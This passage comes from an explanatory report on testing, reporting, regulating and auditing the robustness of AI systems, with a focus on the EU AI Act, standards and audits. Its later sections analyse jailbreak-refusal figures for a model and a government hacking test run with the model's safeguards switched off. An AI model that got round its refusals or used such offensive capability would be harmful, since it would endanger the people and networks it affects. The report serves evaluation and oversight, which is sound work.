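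The customer can monitor the service by running a fixed set of private questions, in normal and perturbed versions, every day or week. Repeated runs at the start show how many answers normally differ by chance, and a much larger difference later suggests that the service has changed. Even an improved model can cause failures, for example if it writes dates in a format that the customer's software cannot read.

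Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed, which largely solves the problem until the provider retires them. Before switching to a replacement, the customer should run the full robustness test on it. If no fixed version is available, any robustness claim should include the test dates, and the customer needs a fallback in case the weekly check fails.

### Logs, monitoring and incidents under the EU AI Act

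The EU AI Act makes parts of this scheme mandatory for high-risk systems, once its rules for them apply. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging that went out for comment in May 2026, specifies that the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was working, and to verify that it was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, such as when a sensor reading stays frozen. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

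Article 72, in the text adopted in 2024, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, which include robustness. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. The provider must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Companies that already monitor products under certain other EU laws can add the required elements to their existing plans. The article does not specify alarm limits, sample sizes or monitoring intervals.

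Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of such a link, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AESIA's guide to incidents explains that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must report the incident itself if it cannot reach the provider. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A system that retrains itself after every alarm could destroy evidence needed for that inquiry, so the provider needs to keep a copy of each version.

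AESIA's non-binding monitoring guide gives more practical detail than the Act. It turns each measurement into an indicator by adding an acceptable range and a consequence for going outside it. If an insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640, the monitoring system alerts the supervisors, who inspect the logs and write an incident report. AESIA's robustness guide adds that the system should be able to shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time.

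Some of the guide's examples need more care with limits. AESIA gives 70 to 99 mg/dL as the acceptable blood sugar range for the pump's user. That is close to the normal fasting range for a healthy person, but doctors commonly set a target of 70 to 180 for people with diabetes, so the narrower range would trigger alarms for much of the day. The guide also gives good advice to keep a history of test results, because a fall from 99.8 to 99.6 and then 99.2 per cent could go unnoticed while the minimum is 98. However, if each test had 500 cases, these figures would represent one, two and four errors, and the increase could easily be chance.

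### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

If every update needed a new approval, a manufacturer might keep using a model whose performance is declining. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application.

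In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. For a tuberculosis classifier, a plan might allow the developer to retrain on X-rays from new scanners and release the new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of patients with tuberculosis on every old and new scanner. Using the classifier to look for lung cancer would be a new purpose and need a new application.

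The EU AI Act similarly treats a change as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment. Under both systems, the value of advance approval depends on the test in the plan. If the manufacturer reuses the same test set for every update and keeps only versions that pass, the model will gradually overfit to that set, and its score will overstate its performance on new patients. A plan can prevent this by requiring fresh test cases for each release.

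## Reporting robustness results

Few buyers or regulators can rerun a robustness test, so most depend on the developer's written report. Suppose the maker of the road-sign classifier in the earlier example advertises it as "94 per cent robust to fog". This could mean that it reads 94 per cent of signs correctly in fog, that 94 per cent of its answers stay the same, or that it keeps 94 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy. Only the last is true of this classifier, which read 95 per cent of signs correctly in clear weather and 89 per cent in fog.

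A complete report can fit in one paragraph. The details of the product and the photographs in this one are invented.

> In October 2026, the developer tested whether version 3.2 of the classifier stays accurate in daytime fog. The classifier read 95 per cent of German road signs in clear photographs and 89 per cent of the same signs in synthetic fog with a visibility of 60 metres, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 7.3). The test plan of 1 September required the upper end of the interval to be below 7 points, so the classifier failed. The test used 2,000 photographs of different signs, from journeys that supplied no training data. The classifier ran once per image, in 8-bit arithmetic on the car's chip, and a second run on the clear images gave identical labels. Before the test, the team removed 41 photographs in which two people could not read the sign even without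 fog. The classifier did worst on temporary signs at roadworks, reading 156 of 200 correctly in fog (78 per cent, interval 72 to 83). The team did not test real fog, denser fog, fog at night or deliberate attacks. The fog program, its settings and the random seed are available on request.

The advertisement and the paragraph describe the same test, but only the paragraph reveals that the classifier failed it.

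A reader needs the claim, the interval, the threshold and the untested conditions to interpret the result. To compare it with another product's result, the reader also needs the severity, data source, baseline and metric, because Owotogbe and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare when these differ. To repeat the test, the reader needs the exact version, the settings and the program that made the fog. The date matters because evaluation results are generally "time-bound", according to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025).

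Excluding test cases can change whether a system passes. In fog, the classifier misread 150 signs that it had read correctly without fog. If the team had excluded 41 of those signs after the test, the drop would have shrunk from 6 points to 4, and the classifier would have passed.

### An average, a curve and a table

The table gives the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers, in per cent, at four densities of fog.

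| | Light | Moderate | Dense | Very dense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95 | 90 | 60 | 35 | 70 |
| Classifier B | 80 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 70 |

Reporting only the average makes A and B look equally good. A severity curve, which plots performance against the strength of the perturbation, shows that A is better in light fog and B in dense fog. It also shows where performance starts to drop sharply. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, passes a 95 per cent mark at a visibility of 62.5 metres but fails it at 15.6 metres, so the tester knows to add measurements between those distances.

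A curve of score against perturbation strength is most useful when it shows strength on a physical scale, such as metres of visibility, and has an uncertainty interval at each point. It should also include the score without the perturbation and the score that guessing would give, so that readers can see how much of the system's ability remains as the perturbation gets stronger.

A curve still averages over every condition except severity. Classifier A's 90 per cent in moderate fog could be an average of 96 per cent by day and 66 per cent at dusk, if a fifth of the images show dusk. A table by condition would show this difference, but each cell would contain fewer cases and so have a wider interval. A report can give the curve first, then a table for the conditions that matter most to users.

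### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

Selective reporting means choosing which perturbations, severities or runs to report after seeing the results. It can give a false impression even when every published number is correct. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B averages 85.5 per cent across visibilities of 62.5 and 15.6 metres, but including its 38 per cent at 7.8 metres lowers the average to about 70 per cent.

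Choosing among runs has a smaller effect, but readers cannot detect it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the true average. A developer who compares the worst of five normal runs with the best of five perturbed runs makes the drop look about 3.5 points smaller than it is.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the evaluator deposits a dated plan before the test and reports every result the plan called for. The evaluator can also report later discoveries if they are labeled as such. These are often valuable, because an unexpected failure may reveal a condition nobody had listed, but they can support a claim only after a new test on fresh data.

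Some changes during a test are legitimate. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do may have to adjust the prompts until the model attempts the intended task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' evaluation bodies, recommends that evaluators record each such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance covers automated capability tests and excludes attack tests, but the same record would suit a robustness test because readers could see whether the evaluator fixed a fault or kept changing the test until the system passed.

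### What the EU AI Act requires in writing

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write two documents. The first is technical documentation for the authorities and for the independent bodies that assess some products (Article 11). Providers must keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists its contents. The second is instructions for use, which providers give to deployers (Article 13). The table summarises the text adopted in 2024.

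| Item | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version and its relation to earlier ones | Not named |
| Robustness | Metrics used to measure it | Level tested and expected, and known circumstances that may affect it |
| Test data | Main characteristics | Relevant information, where appropriate |
| Groups of people | Accuracy for specific groups | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |
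| Hardware | Hardware the system is meant to run on | Computing resources it needs |
| Test records | Test logs and all test reports, dated and signed | Not named |
| Severity, number of cases, interval | Not named | Not named |

The requirement to include *all* test reports makes selective reporting harder, because a provider that tested five times cannot lawfully file only the best report. But this protects only the authorities, since a hospital that buys a classifier receives the instructions, which must include a level of robustness but need not include the number of cases used to measure it. Article 13 requires the information to be complete, correct and clear, so an authority could object to a claim such as "94 per cent robust". The Act does not specify how much detail is enough, leaving that to standards and the authorities.

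Under AESIA's non-binding guide to robustness, the provider should document the minimum value it guarantees for each robustness metric, the ranges of inputs and settings for which the guarantee holds, and the expected response time. When the system cannot guarantee these values, the provider must give the deployer a way to alert a human operator or stop the system. The provider should also update the document after each retraining, relevant modification or change in the operating context.

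The guide's advice on certifying robustness is weaker. It suggests considering the Hippocratic License and RAIL, which forbid harmful uses of software. These licences contain no measurements, so they are not evidence that a system works in conditions such as fog.

### Model cards, system cards and NIST's guidance

Where the law doesn't prescribe a format, developers mostly choose their own. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, test data and results. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) proposed the format and called for results broken down by group and by condition, such as lighting, which would suit a robustness report well. A system card is a longer document that a laboratory publishes with a new model, and it usually also covers the model's safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. The developer decides which tests to include in either document.

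NIST proposed more uniform practices in January 2026, when it published a first draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising. It also suggests publishing results for individual test items and, as an emerging practice, transcripts of what the model did. Outsiders can use item-level results to calculate a paired interval that the original report left out.

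The NIST AI 800-2 draft is mainly about capability, though it acknowledges that many of its practices also apply to robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind Rabanser and colleagues' agent tests, recommends that reports also include the change in performance under perturbations, the variation between runs on each task, and the worst outcomes as well as the average.

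The comment to NIST says that agents often handle infrastructure failures gracefully but have trouble with rewordings. It doesn't mention that the agents met a failure in only about 2 per cent of tool calls. Including that severity figure would have improved the comment, because without it a policymaker could conclude, without good evidence, that tool failures are a minor risk.

NIST is also working on general templates for documenting models and datasets. In *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), it was still asking how to fit descriptions of tests into these templates.

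### How often reports omit basic settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric was reported with a few settings needed to repeat the test: the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, the harness, evaluation plan and run limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of combinations. The temperature was missing for 93.9 per cent, and the evaluation plan and run limits were missing for every agent result.

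Both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside parties supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none.

These figures cover only the information that reached shared databases and leaderboards. A developer may have stated the temperature in a document that the researchers' software did not read, so the true omission rate could be lower. However, the short list of settings leaves out the random seed and the hardware, and changes in hardware and batch size alone can move a reasoning model's score by several points on a small test. Some of the 3.5 per cent of results that passed the check would therefore still be hard to repeat.

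Missing settings matter less when several parties test the same model and agree. But only 1.8 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of 181 sets of results that different organisations reported for the same metric, 94 contained differences above the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. The comparison ignores sampling error, so chance explains some of these differences, but nobody can work out how many without the settings.

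The database also has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but this field was empty for every benchmark. This is only weak evidence that nobody preregisters, because Reuel and colleagues designed their cards to cover what appears in published reports and largely left commitments made before a test to other registers.

Their scheme combines information about the benchmark, the run and the model in one record, and shows the reader what is missing. They compare it with 15 others, including model cards, Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM, and find that only theirs fully covers all six functions they list. They chose the functions, so the comparison is more useful for seeing what the scheme does than for judging whether it is the best. Software fills in most of the record, which is a practical advantage because developers have often ignored forms they had to complete by hand.

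### A robustness figure for GPT-6 Astra

In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. As evidence, OpenAI cites offline tests, internal and external attack tests, and regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Passing a regression test shows that OpenAI has blocked an old attack, but gives little evidence about new ones.

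OpenAI gives figures for one area, jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks. On its own set of these jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a reduction of about four fifths. This is more informative than "significantly more robust" because it specifies both models, the kind of attack and a baseline.

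The reported result for Astra does not include the number of requests. With 200 requests, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 87 to 95 per cent, and with 2,000 from about 90 to 93. The number of tries an attacker gets matters even more. If each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would succeed 59 per cent of the time.

A reader would also need to know whether OpenAI had used any of the same jailbreaks to improve Astra, because that would make the comparison with the older model too favourable. The system under test is also unclear, because OpenAI applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers risky and the sentence does not state which limit was in force. Finally, a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent, so the figure needs to appear beside the share of legitimate security questions that Astra refused.

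### A hacking test that disclosed its conditions

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a good example of how to report test conditions, although it measures what models can do rather than their robustness. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the British institute built for hacking tests. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

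The institute states that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further conditions: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

All three conditions make a break-in easier, so the result is strong evidence of what the models can do against a well-secured but unmonitored network, and weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with them against a real company. Disclosing the setup error lets readers see that the result may overstate the models' ability, but only repeat runs without the head start could measure by how much. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

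A report that says a model succeeded in "every completed run" should also state how many runs were started and how many were completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out that run is fair if the problem had nothing to do with the model, and counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate only to 92 per cent. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

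People tend to leave out the test conditions when they repeat a result. The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the time of the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting the main conditions and a typical value in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone who quotes the sentence includes them.

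### What to publish and what to withhold

A full report of an attack test can help attackers repeat the attack. If a pattern of stickers makes a car misread stop signs, publishing the pattern endangers people until the manufacturer has updated every car. But withholding everything leaves buyers unable to judge the risk and lets developers hide embarrassing results by claiming they are too dangerous to publish.

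ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, treats openness as the default and proposes different levels of detail for different readers. Developers receive the full description of a weakness so they can fix it. Governments and trusted evaluation bodies may receive sensitive material under controls. The public receives an account of the method and results that does not help anyone repeat the attack. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters more when readers have to take some of the report on trust.

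For the stickers, the public version could state the attacker's budget, the number of attempts and the success rate, while only the manufacturer and the regulator receive the pattern. How long to withhold it depends on how soon the manufacturer can fix the weakness and how easily others could find it. Withholding the pattern achieves little when any competent attacker would discover it in a day.

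Once test questions and images are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being more robust. ISED recommends keeping part of each dataset private and warns that withholding a small part may not be enough, because developers can generate similar training examples from the published part. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on private data. An independent laboratory can hold this data, run every developer's system on it, and publish how it built the set along with a few invented examples.

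None of this justifies leaving out the number of cases, the interval, the threshold or the model version, which would hardly help an attacker. Neither would the temperature or the answer length, so security is a poor explanation for most of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues counted.

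## Laws, standards and audits that govern robustness testing

The EU AI Act makes robustness a condition for selling high-risk AI systems, but it does not describe a robustness test. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, checks the results, and cites each acceptable standard in the Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance by other means.

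### From Article 15 to a test

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the final text of the duty in five paragraphs:

- 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.
- 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.
- 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.
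- 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, for example with inputs designed to cause a mistake.

Commentary on the 2021 proposal uses different paragraph numbers because the paragraph on benchmarks was added later. In the proposal, the paragraph on errors and faults was Article 15(3).

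None of the five paragraphs specifies a perturbation, a severity or a pass mark. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine the difficulties of putting these provisions into practice in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and hope to inform the standards and the benchmarks under Article 15(2). Until those exist, the provider has to decide what each phrase means for the test. The examples in this table are for an imaginary system that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

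| Words in Article 15 | What the provider has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Perturbations and their severity | Blur, a rotated image, a file with half the picture missing |
| "the environment in which the system operates" | Domain of use | Adults, five models of scanner |
| "appropriate level" | Metric and threshold | At least 90 per cent of ill patients caught at every hospital |
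| "throughout their lifecycle" | When to repeat the test | After each retraining and for each new scanner |
| "feedback loops" | Which data the system has not influenced | Diagnoses by doctors who had not seen the system's answer |

Another provider could choose 80 per cent, leave out rotated images, and also claim to comply.

Article 15(4) covers some of what engineers call resilience, because it lets providers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Suppose the X-ray classifier often fails on blurred images, but a filter detects the blur and sends those images to a radiologist. The product may then comply even though the classifier is not robust to blur. To support a claim of compliance, the provider has to test the classifier and filter together and count the images sent to the radiologist, because a filter that rejected half of all X-rays would prevent many errors but save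 the hospital little work.

The law also puts adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), separate from other kinds of robustness, though engineers often don't make this distinction. A different European standard will cover it.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due partly to late standards and partly to the slow creation of national authorities.

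Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although the 2024 text sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply can keep selling others of the same type and model. A provider that discovers a weakness therefore has a reason to delay a redesign, because the improved version would have to meet all the requirements.

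Some products fall outside Article 15. Cars come under vehicle-approval law, so the maker of a road-sign classifier mainly has to follow vehicle rules. The 2026 regulation treats machinery similarly and requires the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough that parts of Articles 9 to 15 can be limited.

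### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the current request for standards. It replaced a 2023 request and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision. The current request expires on 28 February 2027.

The request covers ten subjects and treats accuracy in some detail. The accuracy standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, and it must offer metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. The request defines accuracy broadly, as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The passage on robustness has two sentences, which ask for specifications and require them to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)".

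The request gives data, logging and human oversight two sentences each, as it does robustness, so accuracy is the exception. The general part of the request asks all the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and criteria that others can verify objectively. Standards must also offer at least a range of technical options that a provider can choose from to suit the system's purpose. A robustness standard that only repeated Article 15(4) would not meet these conditions.

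The request also allows CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose. CEN and CENELEC cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard. The European robustness standard therefore cannot just refer to ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests.

Optional wording is a further obstacle. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The ISO/IEC draft contains requirements, such as setting a threshold in advance, but its clause on attacks only lists what evaluators "can" do. CEN and CENELEC would have to rewrite that clause before it could serve as a legal benchmark.

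### Where the drafts stand

CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN, the German standards institute, still lists Part 2 under the accuracy and robustness title, but the summary in its *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, gives the title of Part 2 as "Transparency" and includes no part on accuracy or robustness.

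The committee probably reassigned Part 2 to transparency and moved its original subjects to other parts. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is Part 5, a project that DIN dates from 4 August 2026 and for which it lists no draft. Despite its German title, the January 2027 draft of Part 2 is probably about transparency.

| Document | Subject | Status |
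|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, despite DIN's title | DIN lists a draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project with a published scope |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Started on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including attacks on models | Public enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | Vote on the draft closed, still unpublished in June 2026 |

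The last entry is an international project, so even after ISO/IEC publishes it, following it will not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

The cybersecurity draft is much further along. The contents list in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* includes clauses on choosing relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. These address gaps in the ISO/IEC draft. But the clause on adversarial testing is at most two pages long and the one on acceptance criteria is less than a page, so they are unlikely to set detailed attack budgets for different kinds of system. The draft allows a provider to replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another and justify this in the technical documentation.

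In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by asking for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. This saves months, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

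The robustness standard may arrive too late for providers to use it before the rules apply on 2 December 2027. The cybersecurity standard is due to take about eight months from the start of its enquiry to publication. If the robustness standard takes as long, its enquiry must start by the end of March 2027 for the standard to be published by 2 December. Even then, the Commission would have no time to assess it, and providers would have no time to run the tests. The Commission's request for the standards expires at the end of February 2027 unless the Commission extends it. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own common specifications.

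Meanwhile, a provider can use the ISO/IEC draft as a working method if it adds what the draft leaves out, such as a confidence interval and a full attack budget. The provider would still have to persuade an authority that the result is "appropriate".

### General rules or rules for each sector

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, who distinguished robustness "of what" from robustness "to what", argue that general standards leave too much for the provider to decide. The relevant disturbances depend on the use case, data and model, so a single standard for all high-risk systems has to stay vague about them. The researchers propose a layered system in which general standards supply common principles and terms, and sector standards identify the risks in a field and suggest suitable tests. A repository would hold these tests, and providers could add new ones and share what they learned.

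The JRC's brief puts more weight on the general layer. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, but calls for clear requirements that apply across sectors. For robustness, this means "explicitly defining the conditions under which robustness assessment has to be carried out". The brief warns that having many requirements would be counterproductive, particularly if they were abstract. It gives the views of its seven authors, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

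The two proposals overlap, because the JRC also allows additional requirements for particular sectors or kinds of system. They differ over where most of the useful detail should go, and the right place depends on the kind of detail. A general standard can require matched pairs where possible, a threshold set in advance, an interval that allows for related test items, and a record of excluded cases. These rules apply equally to X-rays, road signs and job applications. But a hospital can't use a general standard to decide whether tampering or a new scanner is the greater concern, and the kidney-cancer and tuberculosis studies differed on this.

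Sector rules can be precise. EU vehicle law, for example, has a formula for when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. But that formula is based on the physics of braking, and nobody has a comparable one for a recruitment system that reads unusually worded CVs.

Sector standards would also take time, and Europe has not yet produced the general standard. A repository could grow faster, but the presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's assessment of a particular standard. Methods that providers add later could inform a test but would not give rise to that presumption. Somebody would have to review them, since a provider might submit a test mainly because its own product passes.

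It would be sensible to make the general rules about evidence binding first and add sector lists of perturbations as experience accumulates. The scope of Part 4 on accuracy, which is "not specific to any particular sector", suggests that the committee is starting with general rules. If Part 5 takes the same approach without strict rules about evidence, it will leave providers with most of the choices they have now.

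### Who writes the standards

The experts who draft a robustness standard make seemingly technical choices that can decide whether a product passes. For example, the verdict on the road-sign classifier depended on whether the limit applied to the measured drop or to the upper end of its interval. The public therefore has an interest in knowing who these experts work for.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and it wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public. In its reply, the European Commission described drafting as a private activity that it monitors but does not control. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. It had told the group, in answer to an earlier request, that it held no documents showing the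 experts' affiliations.

The Commission plans to have its own staff check whether the finished standards meet the Act's requirements and the terms of the request. As practice, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts in February 2025.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises a decision of 25 November 2026 that found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether large companies dominate the drafting. CEN and CENELEC maintain that the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including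 small companies, academics and campaign groups. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because there is no public list of affiliations.

### Voluntary approaches in the United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal law that requires robustness testing. NIST, its standards institute, publishes voluntary guidance, chiefly the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework recommends that organisations demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use, and document the limits of what they can conclude about other conditions. It does not specify which perturbations to test or what score counts as a pass. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as AI testing that it offers to private standards bodies for further development. Customers can make NIST's guidance binding through a contract, and regulators of particular products,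 such as the FDA for medical devices, can impose their own requirements.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, also voluntary, in 2022. It combines questions about a company's procedures with software that runs technical tests, including robustness tests. For an image classifier, the software can add blur, noise or weather effects and measure the change in accuracy. This is closer to a test protocol than anything in Article 15. But AI Verify checks a company's own claims and sets no pass mark, so a classifier that loses 20 percentage points of accuracy in fog can still complete the procedure. Customers who receive the test report have to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

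### What an audit should contain

A legal requirement has little effect if nobody checks the provider's evidence. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products whose own laws already require an outside check. A biometrics provider can choose to assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards, but it needs a notified body if no such standards exist. A lenient robustness standard could therefore weaken the test and also let biometrics providers skip the outside assessment that might have found the test inadequate.

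Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what an audit of robustness should include. They reviewed 74 studies, surveyed 128 practitioners and identified 44 requirements. The practitioners rated the 43 requirements that came from the literature, and 81.2 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. Twenty-two of the 43 concern the audit's activities and evidence, 16 concern people and organisations, and five concern the qualities of the audit itself.

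The survey can help identify anything on the list that practitioners consider misguided, but it is weak evidence that the list works. Only 8.3 per cent of the people approached responded, and they may care more about robustness audits than those who did not. Of the 128 respondents, 42 had audited or assessed robustness themselves. If 81 per cent of those 42 agreed with a requirement, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 69 to 93 per cent. People also readily agree that an audit should have a clear scope or good evidence, but find it much harder to say how much evidence is enough.

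Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. In a good trial, two teams of auditors would separately apply them to the same system and then compare verdicts. If one team passed the system and the other failed it, the requirements would need more precise wording, no matter how many practitioners agreed with them.

### Three kinds of access for auditors

How much an auditor can find out also depends on the access the provider gives. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the code and the signals inside the network. Documentary access covers the provider's plans, logs, data records and reports.

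| Access | What the auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Failure rates in fog, with typing errors or on images from a new hospital | Weaknesses that only an attacker with the weights could find easily, and overlap between test and training data |
| White-box | Resistance to attacks adapted to the system's defences, and mathematical proofs | Failed tests that the provider left out of its report |
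| Documentary | Whether the threshold came before the test, and which cases the team excluded | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

Auditors need documents even when they have white-box access, which is often treated as the most complete kind. If the maker of the road-sign classifier had removed misread signs after the test, an auditor with the weights could rerun the network on the remaining signs and get exactly the drop the maker reported. The auditor could discover the missing signs only from the original test plan or the logs.

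An audit based only on documents can overstate a system's robustness, even when the records are complete and honest. In the study by Yu, Feng and colleagues, adapting the attack to the defence roughly halved the measured robust accuracy. If a provider had run only the standard attack, an auditor reading its records would see only the higher figure.

Black-box access is enough for most tests with natural disturbances, and it also covers every step between the customer's input and the answer. But the auditor needs to know that the version under test is the one customers receive. A provider could connect the auditor to a newer model, or switch off a limit on computing time that applies to everyone else. The auditor can guard against this by sending some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account, or by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights.

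Providers have reason to restrict auditors' access to model weights, because the weights are valuable trade secrets and giving an auditor a copy increases the risk of theft. The auditor can instead test the model on the provider's premises or through a secure connection that blocks downloads.

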